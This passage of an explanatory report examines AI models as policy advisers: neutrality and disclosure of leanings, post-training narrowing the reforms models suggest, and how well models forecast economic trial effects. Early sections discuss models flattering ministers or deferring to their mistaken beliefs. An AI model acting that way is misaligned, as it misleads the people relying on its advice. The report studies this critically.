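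A model can reasonably stay neutral about a policy's goals, but not about arithmetic. If a contribution rate is too low to pay for the promised pensions, the model should not present the shortfall as one of two perspectives. Disputed forecasts, such as how many workers will leave registered jobs when contributions rise, fall between goals and arithmetic. A neutral answer to that question would give a range and say what it depends on. A list of points for and against can look just as neutral while hiding that most of the evidence is on one side.

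Pradhan and colleagues argue that models should disclose their leanings. Training on human writing may make some leanings unavoidable, but users can allow for the ones they know about. Disclosure would also let outsiders measure how often a model's view shapes its advice. Pradhan and colleagues concede that disclosure would not remove the influence, citing research in which labels warning people about flattering AI changed what they thought of the system but did not reliably make them less susceptible to it. Disclosure can also mislead when the model's preference is weak. Claude Sonnet 5 took a strong side on only 4% of policy questions, so announcing "my view is that you should raise the pension age" would suggest a conviction that its forced choices do not show. It would be more candid to say that the question is close and that another run might come out differently.

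The argument for following the user is about who has the right to decide. Voters elected the minister, and civil servants are expected to help achieve the government's goal once they have been told it. OpenAI makes a related argument that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be ruling on moral questions for a very large number of people. The decision is still political when a model overrides the minister, because the model's position came from training that a company controls.

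A minister who hears only a better version of the opinion they already held becomes more confident without learning anything. Developers are trying to reduce flattery. In October 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to use less flattering language for some users, according to Releasebot. But a reply without compliments can still argue for whatever the user wanted.

Much of this disagreement goes away if a model treats the user's goals and beliefs differently. When a minister says "I want to keep pensions at half of wages", a model has good reason to accept that and work out how. If the minister instead says "I want to raise contributions, because nobody will stop working over it", the model should accept the goal but challenge the belief, since the necessary rate rises if workers drop out. The users in the study gave preferences without reasons, so a high ask influence could mean that a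 model respected their goals or that it deferred to their mistaken beliefs. An experiment could distinguish these by giving each simulated minister a goal and a factual claim, varying them independently, and checking which one the advice follows.

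## Which reforms do models suggest, and which do they leave out?

When people ask for the best solution to a social problem, models tend to return to a few familiar proposals. On climate change, they repeatedly suggest renewable energy and energy efficiency but seldom suggest changes to political or economic institutions. Post-training appears to cause much of this narrowing. An adviser should leave out weak options, so a short list is not always bad, but most of the research does not test whether the missing options were any good.

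Advice can be accurate about every option it covers and still mislead. An answer to the pension question that covers only a later pension age and private saving, for example, leaves out paying part of the bill from general taxation. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, define the problem as one of coverage:

coverage = valid options mentioned ÷ all valid options

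An answer that names two of six pension reforms worth considering has a coverage of one third. Kirsten and colleagues found low coverage in mathematics and general knowledge. There are at least 200 known proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but the models they asked ten times gave Euclid's proof every time. When asked to write about a famous physicist, models named about 6% of the people on the matching Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. Coverage is harder to calculate in policy because people disagree about which reforms belong on the full list.

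### Early evidence from four chatbots

The claim that AI advice favours cautious reform is based in large part on *Does artificial intelligence bias perceptions of environmental challenges?*, a 2025 paper in Environmental Research Letters by Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia and colleagues. According to Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025), three researchers each asked four chatbots 14 questions about each of nine environmental problems, from climate change to marine plastic. The chatbots were OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Instant and Claude 2. The team listed biases from earlier research, looked for each one in the 1,512 responses, and counted how often particular words appeared.

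In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven writes that the chatbots mostly proposed incremental changes, such as sustainable technologies and public education, and avoided ideas such as rethinking endless economic growth. They looked to governments for solutions and rarely mentioned businesses or investors. They gave businesses some of the blame for environmental problems but overlooked finance. They often described Indigenous peoples as vulnerable but paid little attention to women or Black communities. The newer chatbots were as biased as the older ones.

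Some of these findings are stronger criticisms than others. Van der Ven told Anthropocene that the chatbots kept recommending public awareness despite overwhelming evidence that it doesn't work. If that is right, the advice is bad regardless of the reader's politics. The emphasis on governments is easier to defend, since only a government can introduce a carbon tax. Whether an answer should question economic growth depends partly on values, and the chatbots' users differ in theirs.

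All four chatbots are now several generations old, and later research suggests that models do not consistently defend the status quo. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 newer models with questions from a German survey of environmental attitudes. Nineteen scored above the average German on both emotional concern for the environment and beliefs about it, and only four scored below on both. But most of the models proposed a price of between €50 and €200 for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, well under the €300 of damage that the German Environment Agency estimates. Most also set this price at or below their own estimate of the economic cost. A model can therefore score higher than the public on environmental concern and still recommend a modest policy. The €300 figure is open to dispute, because it depends on how much weight the agency gives to future generations.

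### What post-training does to the range of ideas

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, looked for the stage of training at which ideas disappear. From each of eight open families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, they took a base model, which has had no post-training, a post-trained model of similar size (about 8 billion parameters) and a larger post-trained model. They added low-cost models from four leading developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick) and ClimateGPT, a model trained to answer climate questions.

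Each model answered 64 versions of one question 50 times, for 92,800 answers in total. The versions combined four adjectives, four nouns and four aims. One asked for a sentence describing "the most promising concrete solution to resolve the climate crisis". GPT-5-mini picked out the key terms in each answer. Peter and colleagues sorted 12,000 of the terms into 48 topics with help from a clustering program. A second program assigned the rest to the topics with the most similar terms, and was right nearly 90% of the time when they checked.

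To measure how widely a model's ideas ranged, they turned the terms into embeddings and calculated how far apart their meanings were:

spread = average distance between every pair of terms in the 50 answers to one prompt

Identical terms have a distance of zero, so repetition lowers the spread. Suppose four answers about pensions yield "pension age" three times and "sales tax" once, and the two terms are 0.6 apart. Three of the six pairs are identical and the other three are 0.6 apart, so the spread is 0.3. If all four terms were different and each was 0.6 from the others, the spread would be 0.6.

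Base models had the widest spread. Post-trained models of the same size had a narrower spread, and larger post-trained models had the narrowest. The four leading models had a wider spread than the larger post-trained models, but no wider than the small ones.

A spread does not identify the missing ideas, so Peter and colleagues also estimated how post-training changed the chance that an answer mentioned each topic:

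log-odds of a mention = baseline + effect of post-training + effect of model family + effect of prompt wording

The odds are the chance of a mention divided by the chance of no mention. The last two terms account for model families that mention nuclear power unusually often even before post-training, and for wordings that happen to elicit mentions of flood barriers. The equation also includes a separate effect for larger post-trained models.

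Post-training made models much more likely to mention renewable energy and less likely to mention alternative economic systems or what the study calls socio-political approaches, such as collective action and systemic change. In one example, the base version of Gemma 2 proposed transforming society, starting from social and economic justice, while the post-trained version proposed renewable energy and carbon capture.

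The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for the larger post-trained models as for the small base models. Peter and colleagues describe renewable energy as appearing almost 50 times more often, but odds are not the same as frequency. If a base model mentioned renewables in 10% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to 83%, or about eight times as often. The study had no large base models, so the comparison also can't separate the effect of post-training from that of size.

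Small post-trained models also dropped nuclear power, but the leading models included it and promoted carbon pricing more than older models did. The leading models were even less likely than the small ones to suggest alternative economic systems and socio-political approaches.

Comparing small models of equal size isolates the effect of post-training better, though not perfectly. Base models completed a sentence that began "If I had to describe", while post-trained models received an instruction. Post-trained models also tended to answer more concisely, which leaves room for fewer topics. The one-sentence limit has a similar effect, since a model that names one "best" solution must omit nearly everything else, even if its ten-page answer might include carbon pricing, nuclear power and a dozen social reforms.

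Every prompt also asked for something "concrete". Because post-training teaches models to follow instructions, this wording may have steered them toward projects such as wind farms and away from systemic change. Some models responded as if the word meant the building material. OLMo 3, for example, answered a question about surviving climate change by recommending a reinforced concrete structure. The four leading models were cheap, fast versions available in early 2026, so the much stronger models of late 2026 may suggest a different range of ideas.

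Models' range has grown over time by at least one measure. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, had 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 write about 155 topics, mostly public issues and the history and notable figures of 12 countries. They extracted 70 million claims, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated how many equally common claims would be as diverse:

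effective number of claims = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of claim i

By this measure, four pension reforms count as 4 if each makes up a quarter of a model's suggestions, but as only 1.8 if one makes up 85% and the other three make up 5% each.

Newer models generally made more varied claims, but every model's claims were less varied than those in the top 40 Google results on the same topics. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, which agrees with the climate study. The increase in newer models is also consistent with that study, because Peter and colleagues compared versions of the same model, while Wright and colleagues compared successive releases.

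### Poverty and homelessness

Peter and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions about poverty and homelessness, using the eight base models and the larger post-trained ones. The average spread fell from 0.71 to 0.59. These are some of the largest shifts, converted from log-odds:

| Topic | Odds of a mention after post-training |
|---|---|
| Universal basic income | About 27 times higher |
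| Retraining for work | About 11 times higher |
| Landlord reform | About 22 times lower |
| Pension reform | About 27 times lower |

The replication supports the finding that post-trained models draw on fewer ideas, but not the claim that they always prefer cautious ones. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need, would change most welfare systems far more than a new law for landlords. Peter and colleagues object to the choice of a basic income because giving people money helps them pay the rent but does nothing about evictions or the supply of housing.

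The drop in how often models suggest pension reform would not affect someone who asks directly about pensions. It could affect a minister who asks how to reduce poverty in a country with many poor pensioners, since the answer may cover only jobs and cash payments for people of working age.

### Whose concerns appear in the answer

A list of reforms also depends on whose problems the adviser has in mind. American federal agencies invite comments on proposed rules before making the rules final, so there is a large record of what different groups want. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments in *DOCKET*. They then had five models from OpenAI and Meta comment on 558 proposed rules and compared the models' comments with those people had written.

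The models commented on 78% to 99% of a proposal's provisions, compared with 46% for human commenters. With a plain prompt, however, they made only 27% to 40% of the claims that people made. Most of the models' own claims had no human match. More than half made a new point on a topic that people had raised. Some of those points may be useful, but the benchmark does not assess their quality.

Spangher and colleagues checked whether models and human commenters took the same side when they addressed the same point. GPT-5-mini agreed with government commenters 65% of the time and with labour unions 48% of the time. Llama 3.3 agreed with them 47% and 26% of the time, respectively. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, which agreed most with industry (68%) and agreed with unions 61% of the time. Four of the five models agreed with unions least. Other human commenters also agreed with unions less than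 with any other group, but the models agreed with unions even less often.

Part of the reason is that few of the models' claims concerned safety: 6%, compared with three-quarters of the unions' claims. An adviser with the same habits might calculate how much a later pension age saves without mentioning that some bricklayers have to stop work at 62 because of back problems.

The study also provides a human comparison for the charge of incrementalism:

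| Share of claims | GPT-5-mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend modifying the rule | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Oppose the rule | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Argue from procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argue from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argue from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The gap is large, but some of it comes from the task. Spangher and colleagues sum up the benchmark's question as "I am proposing this rule, how should it change?", which invites amendments. People who hate a rule may also be more likely to comment than people who accept it, so a model that opposed 30% of rules would not necessarily give better advice. Spangher and colleagues present the human comments as a description of what people said, not as the correct answers.

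Models can also neglect whole regions. In *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise*, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, described research into how chatbots treat conservation justice. Wright and colleagues found that models' knowledge of country-specific topics matched English-language Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language. Policymakers who ask a model about their own country's pension system may therefore get ideas from foreign debates before ideas from domestic ones.

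### Can prompts or specialised models widen the range?

Asking for more ideas only partly broadened the models' recommendations. Peter and colleagues had the four leading models list 15 climate solutions, revise the list to make the ideas bolder and more distinct, and then describe the best one in a sentence. The resulting sentences were more varied than those from the plain prompt, and the models recommended renewable energy less uniformly. But they still almost never suggested alternative economic systems or socio-political approaches, and they suggested clean transport less often.

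This test probably understates the value of brainstorming, because it scored only the final sentence, while a minister would also see the list. In the published example, the list included a ban on diesel fleets, payments to farmers for storing carbon in soil, and legal liability for emissions in supply chains. The final sentence left these out or mentioned them only vaguely. Even so, nearly every item on the list was a technology, a building standard or an environmental regulation.

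Prompting can add more variety in other fields. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that separate sessions with a model produced less varied ideas for fitness products than separate groups of people. The model's ideas became more varied than the human ones when the researchers asked it to work through them step by step and also used another prompting strategy. However, people don't need to agree on what a fitness product is for, and they can easily discard a strange product idea.

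Asking a model to play different people has mixed results. In the American rulemaking study, Spangher and colleagues had each model comment in seven roles, such as an industry representative or an affected individual. Together, GPT-5's seven sets of comments covered 60% of the human claims, up from 38%. But most of the models wrote three to six times as many claims this way, and the share of GPT-5's claims that matched a human claim rose only from 18% to 20%. An official would find more of the real arguments but have to read far more text. Roles also did little to change which groups the models agreed with.

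Role-play is also limited in creative work. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that model personas produced less varied ideas than any of the human groups tested when inventing metaphors. The personas came close to human variety only when their writing became less fluent.

A model can still help identify whose perspectives are missing. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a tool that used GPT-4o to invent three people whose perspectives were missing from a transcript of students discussing their university's sustainability policy. At least one of the invented people had little interest in sustainability. A pensions ministry could do the same with a draft reform, but it should then consult real bricklayers, because the model bases an invented one only on text.

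Using several models also helps, because a second model is a better source of new ideas than a second run of the first. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) covered 23 models and 13 languages. Repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.857, where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models and 0.657 for answers from different people.

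Among the models in the climate study, ClimateGPT kept the range closest to that of the base models, though it also favoured some topics and neglected others. Peter and colleagues conclude that pluralism requires specialised models. One model is weak evidence for that, especially since ClimateGPT differs from the others in age, size and post-training as well as subject, and any of these might explain its wider range. A specialised pension model could also be narrower than a general one if its developers trained it on one country's official reports.

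### When is a narrow answer justified?

A wider range of options is not an improvement if the extra options are bad. Base models repeat what people have written, so they may propose an alternative economic system because it is popular on a forum. Peter and colleagues accept that post-training also removes false and harmful material, and that variety for its own sake is not the goal. Their comparison with base models measures how much post-training changed the models' advice, but not whether the advice got better.

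Models sometimes converge on the same reforms for good reason. Burning fossil fuels causes most greenhouse gas emissions, so advice on cutting them should mention cleaner energy. Incremental reform can also be wise, because small changes to a familiar rule are easier to forecast than a new system and cheaper for a government to reverse. But they may be too small. A country that needs to raise its pension contribution rate from 20% to 30% gains little from an adviser who never suggests more than 21%. Omissions can also weaken advice when the missing option works well. Peter and colleagues cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for the view that social changes often cut emissions faster and more cheaply than technology alone.

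To judge whether models have good reason to suggest the same reforms or are overlooking others, researchers can start with a list of options compiled independently of the models. For pensions, the list could include every reform that a comparable country has adopted, plus those that economists of opposing schools consider serious. If a model leaves tax finance out of a hundred answers, researchers could ask it directly to compare tax finance with the reforms it did suggest. If it has a good reason for the omission, an expert should be able to confirm it. If it rates tax finance as highly as a later pension age, the evidence did not determine which reforms it suggested.

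A model's list of reforms should also change when the facts change. Researchers could test this with two invented countries that are identical except that a third of the workforce in one is unregistered. The case for tax finance is stronger in that country, so a model that responds to evidence should suggest it more often there. A model that gives both countries the same two reforms is probably repeating a stock answer. Neither the climate study nor the rulemaking study included such a test.

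Evidence alone cannot justify every omission. A model might leave out pension cuts because they would hurt old people, but ruling them out for that reason is a value judgement that some voters reject. The answer could still recommend against the cuts, but it should mention the option and give the reason.

How much an omission matters also depends on whether the user notices it. Kirsten and colleagues distinguish the answers a model gives by default from those it can give when asked for alternatives. A pension economist who sees that tax finance is missing can ask about it in the next message, but a newly appointed minister may not know to ask.

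## Can models predict what a reform would do?

Models can forecast the results of many economic experiments with fairly small errors, including experiments whose results appeared after the models' training data ended. A national reform is harder to forecast because it affects people who would never have taken part in an experiment, it can run for decades, and the next government may reverse it. Researchers have done very little testing of models under these conditions, so a good record on experiments supports only part of a model's advice on, for example, redesigning a pension system.

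### Forecasting experiments before the results appear

Asking a model to predict an old experiment proves little, because the result may be in its training data. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reduced this problem by using studies whose results first appeared in 2026. Vivalt found them in two public archives, the American Economic Association's trial registry and the Open Science Framework. Economists often register studies there in advance, publicly describing the participants, the intervention and the outcomes they plan to measure. Nearly all the studies were randomised trials, in which the intervention is assigned at random. The interventions included AI tutoring in schools, online buddies for job seekers and incentives to take HIV medication.

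The models had to forecast treatment effects. A treatment effect is the change in an outcome that an intervention causes, such as the extra share of job seekers who find work because they had a buddy. Vivalt built the set of questions in stages:

| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Find registered studies that might have new results | 100 records |
| Keep those with detailed plans and no earlier public results | 39 papers |
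| Have Claude Opus 5 write questions from the plans alone, and GPT-6 Astra review them | 14,103 questions |
| Match each question to a number in the finished paper | 5,307 questions |
| Convert the results to a common scale | 3,171 questions |
| Drop numbers that are not treatment effects | 3,068 questions |
| Drop poor matches, and 60 questions on how an effect varies with a continuous measure | 1,459 questions from 36 papers |

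Six models then read the plans and forecast each effect without access to the web. Vivalt scored each model only on papers released after that model's stated knowledge cut-off. That left 862 questions from 21 papers for GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the six.

| Forecast | Median error | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 SD | 0.098 SD | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 SD | 0.122 SD | 0.035 |
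| No effect, every time | | | 0.040 |

SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of how much an outcome varies from person to person. For a yes-or-no outcome such as having a job, it depends only on the share of people who say yes:

SD = √(share × (1 − share))

If half of a group is employed, the SD is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, or 50 percentage points. Astra's median error is then about 2.7 points and its mean error 4.9 points. Suppose a training scheme raises employment from 50% to 55%. A forecast with the median error would put the gain at either 2.3 or 7.7 points. Both forecasts have the right sign, but a minister might cancel the scheme based on the first and expand it based on the second. Errors that are small compared with the differences between people can therefore be large compared with the effect of a typical policy.

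Some of this error comes from the trials themselves. A trial with few participants may report an effect of 7 points when the true effect is 5, and a perfect forecast would then appear to miss by 2. Vivalt corrected for this where the papers gave enough information:

adjusted error = average of [(forecast − reported effect)² − (standard error)²]

The standard error measures how far chance typically moves a reported effect. After correcting for this, Astra's squared error was 0.0145, less than half the 0.0323 from using the average of the other papers.

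That average is an easy benchmark to beat, because it gives the same forecast for HIV medication and property tax appeals. A stricter benchmark would use earlier studies of the same intervention. Vivalt approximated this with an older collection of development programmes, predicting each study from others of the same kind. The median error was 0.093 SD, but the older programmes had larger effects, and once Vivalt rescaled them to match, Astra's advantage was no longer statistically significant. The study also has no human forecasts of the same effects, so it does not show whether a labour economist with the same plans would have done as well.

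The models judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Each gave ranges that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and those from GPT-5.1, the oldest model, did so 65% of the time. Predictions with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors. The models were better calibrated here than most models were on contested economic opinions, which would help a ministry decide which effects to test in its own trial.

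A few papers account for much of the total error, so Astra's mean error is nearly twice its median. The result doesn't depend on any single paper, since the mean squared error stays between 0.018 and 0.022 whichever paper is left out. But a minister forecasting a single reform cannot know in advance whether it will be an outlier.

To check whether the models could have seen some results, Vivalt searched for early disclosures in seminar abstracts, slides and press reports, and excluded the papers affected. If leaks had produced the good scores, removing the best-forecast papers should have erased the models' advantage, but every model still beat the average of the other papers after Vivalt removed up to half of them. Some plans described findings from a pilot, a small early version of the study. Without those papers, Astra's squared error rose only to 0.023, against 0.038 for the average.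 This exclusion removed three of Astra's 21 papers but 611 of its 862 questions. Because the questions are spread so unevenly across papers, the test is smaller than it looks from the number of questions.

The plans may have given the models clues that a minister's question would not. Registrations often state the smallest effect that a trial could detect, which hints at what its designers expected. Vivalt also found that models tended to do better with longer plans, and suggested that well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast.

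A model may forecast a reform's results accurately while relying little on the reform itself. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026), researchers had models predict the results of drug trials, then hid the drug and asked again. A large model's skill score fell only from 0.570 to 0.462, so most of its success came from other details, such as who could join the trial and which outcomes it measured. A similar test in economics would hide the policy and keep the rest of the plan. If the forecasts barely changed, the model would be little help in choosing between two pension formulas for the same country.

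### Simulating the participants instead

Models did much worse when researchers had them imitate individual participants. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) used two trials of ways to encourage COVID-19 vaccination. In rural Ghana, villagers watched a short video with a health message, an offer of about $3 or $10 for getting vaccinated, or unrelated content. In Sweden, some adults were eligible for a payment of about $24, and others received nudges such as a quiz. Official records showed who got vaccinated.

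A model read each person's profile, the setting and the treatment, and estimated the probability that the person would get vaccinated. The team then compared the simulated groups to calculate a treatment effect. In the part of the Swedish trial reserved for testing, the payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models that the team had trained on related vaccination studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

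The team also trained the models on a fifth of each trial's participants, as a researcher with pilot data might. Most of the simulated vaccination rates then came close to the real ones, but the estimated treatment effects did not improve in the same way. In the Swedish pilot, the payment group's vaccination rate happened to be only 1.6 percentage points above the comparison group's, and the models trained on that pilot alone estimated an effect of 1.6 to 2.8 points. They had learned the pilot's results, including its chance errors. Overall, a forecast of no effect from any of the Swedish treatments did about as well as the models.

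These trials are too noisy to prove that the models learned nothing about the interventions. In Ghana especially, chance alone could produce errors as large as those of the pilot-trained models. Two other models seemed to succeed. GPT-4o, without extra training, put the Swedish payment's effect at 4.2 points, and one version of Qwen3 came close on all three Ghanaian treatments. Both models came out after the trials' results did, so they may have seen the results in training.

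The vaccination study does not contradict Vivalt's, because the tasks were so different:

| | Vivalt | Batistoni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | The plan for the whole study | One participant's profile, the setting and the treatment |
| What it predicts | The size of the effect | Whether that person will get vaccinated |
| Models | Leading models of 2025 and 2026, reasoning at length | GPT-4o, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, answering without lengthy reasoning |
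| Evidence | 1,459 effects from 36 papers | Eight effects from two trials |

Simulation adds a step where errors can enter. Suppose 70% of people get vaccinated without a payment and 75% with one. A model that predicts 68% and 78% is within 3 points on both rates, but its estimate of the payment's effect is 10 points, twice the true effect of 5.

A larger study also found that models can give realistic answers but inaccurate treatment effects. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small, older models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate attitudes. The models' answers were almost as close to the real ones as those from simple regressions fitted to human data, but their errors in the treatment effects were about twice as large as the regressions' errors. Choosing the prompt that gave the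 most realistic answers increased the errors in the effects in eight of nine cases.

The models also linked attitudes to behaviour too closely. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with environmental action among real participants, but 0.39 among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants. Similarly, if a ministry simulated the response to a later pension age, simulated 60-year-olds who approve of working longer might be too likely to do it.

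Earlier work on simulation was more encouraging. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. Models could also predict the results of economic field experiments, but they did poorly in some cases where gender, ethnicity or social norms mattered. Simulation may therefore be more useful for ranking messages or incentives than for estimating how much each would achieve. Giving a current model both tasks for the same trial would show how much of the gap comes from simulation and how much from the age of the models.

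### When the setting changes

Ministers often have evidence from another country and want to know whether it applies to theirs. *EconCausal* tests this with published findings from leading economics and finance journals. For each finding, a model reads about the setting and predicts whether the study reported a positive effect, a negative one, a mixed one or none that was statistically significant. In one task, the model also sees the result of a comparable study from elsewhere. The average accuracy of 19 models depended heavily on whether the two studies agreed:

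| | Without the other study | With the other study |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies reported the same kind of effect (291 pairs) | 83.3% | 87.7% |
| The studies reported different kinds of effect (124 pairs) | 55.8% | 44.3% |

Evidence from other places improved the models' predictions when it applied to the place being reformed, but otherwise misled them. Suppose a study in a country with plentiful jobs finds that a later pension age keeps people in work. In a country where employers rarely hire anyone over sixty, the same change may mostly move people from pensions to unemployment benefits. A model given the first study might still predict that more people would stay in work in the second country.

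Stronger models were less prone to this. When the two studies differed, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 80.6% of the time and GPT-5.2 47.6%. The problem is also hard for people. On a small sample of such pairs, three economists got 47.2% right, while the closed models averaged 36.3%.

All the models did poorly when a study found no statistically significant effect, predicting that result only about 19% of the time. Some of these misses may come from small studies that failed to detect a real effect. But a model that predicts an effect for almost every reform will make too many reforms look worthwhile or dangerous.

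Models are also less accurate where economic theories conflict. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) identifies 1,056 EconCausal findings for which supporters of markets and supporters of state intervention would expect different results, such as the effect of a minimum wage on hiring. Closed models got 60.8% of these right, compared with 74.5% of the rest. Seventeen of 20 models did better when the evidence favoured the interventionist expectation. The two largest recent Claude models in the test did slightly better when it favoured the pro-market one.

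Guessing is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap that Lee and colleagues interpret as ideological bias. Among findings that matched one of the two expectations, 57.7% matched the interventionist one. An unsure model that guessed the more common answer would therefore do better on the interventionist findings without having any political leaning. The result is thus compatible with the evidence that many models agree slightly more often with market-oriented economists.

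These tests score only the kind of effect a model predicts, not its size. *InterveneBench* (2026), in which models design a study of a real policy, likewise requires only the expected direction and significance of the effect. A model could correctly predict that a later pension age will raise employment but fail to predict whether the increase will be large enough to pay for the reform.

### From a trial to a whole economy

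Even a perfect forecast of a trial's results can be a poor forecast of a national programme's results, because a programme that covers a whole economy has system-wide effects on prices, jobs, behaviour and politics that a small trial can miss. Economists call the effects that work through markets "general equilibrium effects".

Take an invented case in which a government trains 1,000 unemployed people, half of whom would have found work anyway. Training raises their employment rate by 5 points, from 50% to 55%, so 50 more of them have jobs. But 60% of those jobs would otherwise have gone to other people, which leaves a net gain of 20 jobs:

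net gain = gain for participants × (1 − share of jobs taken from others)

net gain = 5 × (1 − 0.6) = 2 points

If the training costs €2,000 per person, each extra job costs €100,000 instead of €40,000. A model that forecast the 5-point gain exactly would still overstate the net gain by 3 points, which is slightly more than Astra's median error for this kind of outcome.

Displacement can also distort the trial's result. If the 30 people who lost out all belonged to a comparison group of 1,000, that group's employment rate would fall from 50% to 47%. The reported gain would then be 8 points, four times the net gain. Vivalt's scores measure how closely a forecast matches the reported effect, so a model that forecast 8 points would get a perfect score.

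A French trial shows that this can happen. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, studied a programme in which private agencies helped young graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. For each of 235 participating local labour markets, they randomly chose what share of eligible job seekers would be offered help: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. They then randomly chose which job seekers got the offers. The areas with no offers showed what would have happened without the programme.

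After eight months, job seekers who were offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than those in the same areas who were not. But those who were not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than job seekers in areas with no programme. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from the comparison group doing worse, and the remaining 0.4 points were not statistically significant. The gains had disappeared by 12 months.

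Only about a third of the people offered the programme enrolled, so participants benefited more than these averages suggest. In their 2012 working paper, Crépon and colleagues estimated that for every 1,000 participants, 36 found a long-term job within eight months because of the programme, while 48 of the 2,300 other job seekers in the same areas missed out on one. They caution against reading this as a net loss, because the estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero. A conventional trial without the untouched areas would have led them to attribute 57 jobs to the programme.

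The share of jobs taken from others also depends on the job market. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, reports that in the most competitive job markets, people without an offer were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have long-term work. In stronger markets, Crépon and colleagues found no significant displacement, and they cite a study of a British programme for unemployed young people that found none either. A model therefore cannot apply a standard discount such as 60%, and needs information about the state of the labour market and who competes with whom. System-wide effects can also increase a benefit, as when vaccinated people protect their neighbours.

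### Decades, politics and reforms without precedent

A pension redesign involves several things that a trial of job counselling does not, and existing tests of models cover them unevenly:

| What the forecast has to capture | Closest test of models | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on people directly affected | Vivalt's forecasts of trials | Most effects on everyone else |
| A setting unlike the one already studied | *EconCausal* | The size of the effect |
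| New rules for everyone at once | *No Note Is an Island* | Jobs, wages and anything after 90 days |
| Effects over decades | None of these | |
| Political response | None of these | |
| A reform with no precedent | Vivalt's trials of new products, in part | New rules for a whole economy |

*No Note Is an Island* (2026) is unusual because it tests forecasts of changes to a whole system, though a small one. Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, has a scheme in which users add fact-checking notes to posts. Models and 12 people who knew the scheme forecast whether activity after each of five platform policy changes would rise, fall or stay within 20% of the level expected without the change. The outcomes include users' reactions to one another, which a trial on a few users could miss. But all 40 questions are about the same five changes, and the expected level is itself an estimate, because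 there was no unchanged version of Weibo to compare against.

Long-range forecasts are difficult to test. Vivalt's sample includes a three-month trial of AI help with patent drafting and a two-year trial of AI tutoring, whereas a new pension formula may take forty years to apply to a whole career. The results of reforms from the 1980s are in the models' training text, so a model that "forecasts" them correctly may only be repeating that text. Researchers could train a model only on text from before an old reform, but it would have far less to learn from than current models. Accuracy over a few months is a poor substitute for a long-range test. In the French programme, a correct forecast for month eight would have been wrong for month 12.

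Political responses can matter as much as economic ones. Suppose a later pension age would save 2% of wages a year from 2040, but there is a 40% chance that a later government cancels it first. The expected saving is then 2 × 0.6 = 1.2% of wages, even if the economic forecast is perfect. Trials provide little evidence about this risk, because the organisers usually keep the rules fixed until the trial ends. Vivalt's sample includes survey experiments on political views, such as support for breaking up large firms, but predicting how an argument changes survey answers is very different from predicting whether a parliament will repeal a pension law.

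An unprecedented reform leaves forecasters without the past cases they normally start from. Vivalt's models did well on some new interventions, including AI tools that hardly existed a few years earlier, but these were additions to schools and workplaces that otherwise stayed the same. Replacing a state pension with a universal basic income would change what people expect from the state, so the Lucas critique applies fully to forecasts based on how they behaved before. The *EconCausal* results suggest that a model may also predict the same result as the most similar familiar reform, even when that result does not apply.

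A model could still be useful here if its forecast ranges were wide enough to reflect its likely error. Vivalt's finding that wider ranges go with larger errors is encouraging, but it comes from trials that resemble one another much more than they resemble a new pension system. A ministry could check a model's ranges by asking it to forecast employment among people in their sixties, once for a six-month rise in the pension age and once for the abolition of the state pension. If the model gives both forecasts equally narrow ranges, the ministry should not trust the range for abolition.

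## Does testing proposals in a simulated economy make them more reliable?

When a language model can try out its proposals in a simulated economy, it chooses policies that score higher in that simulation. The main studies scored those policies only in simulations, so it is unknown whether the policies would also work better in a real economy.

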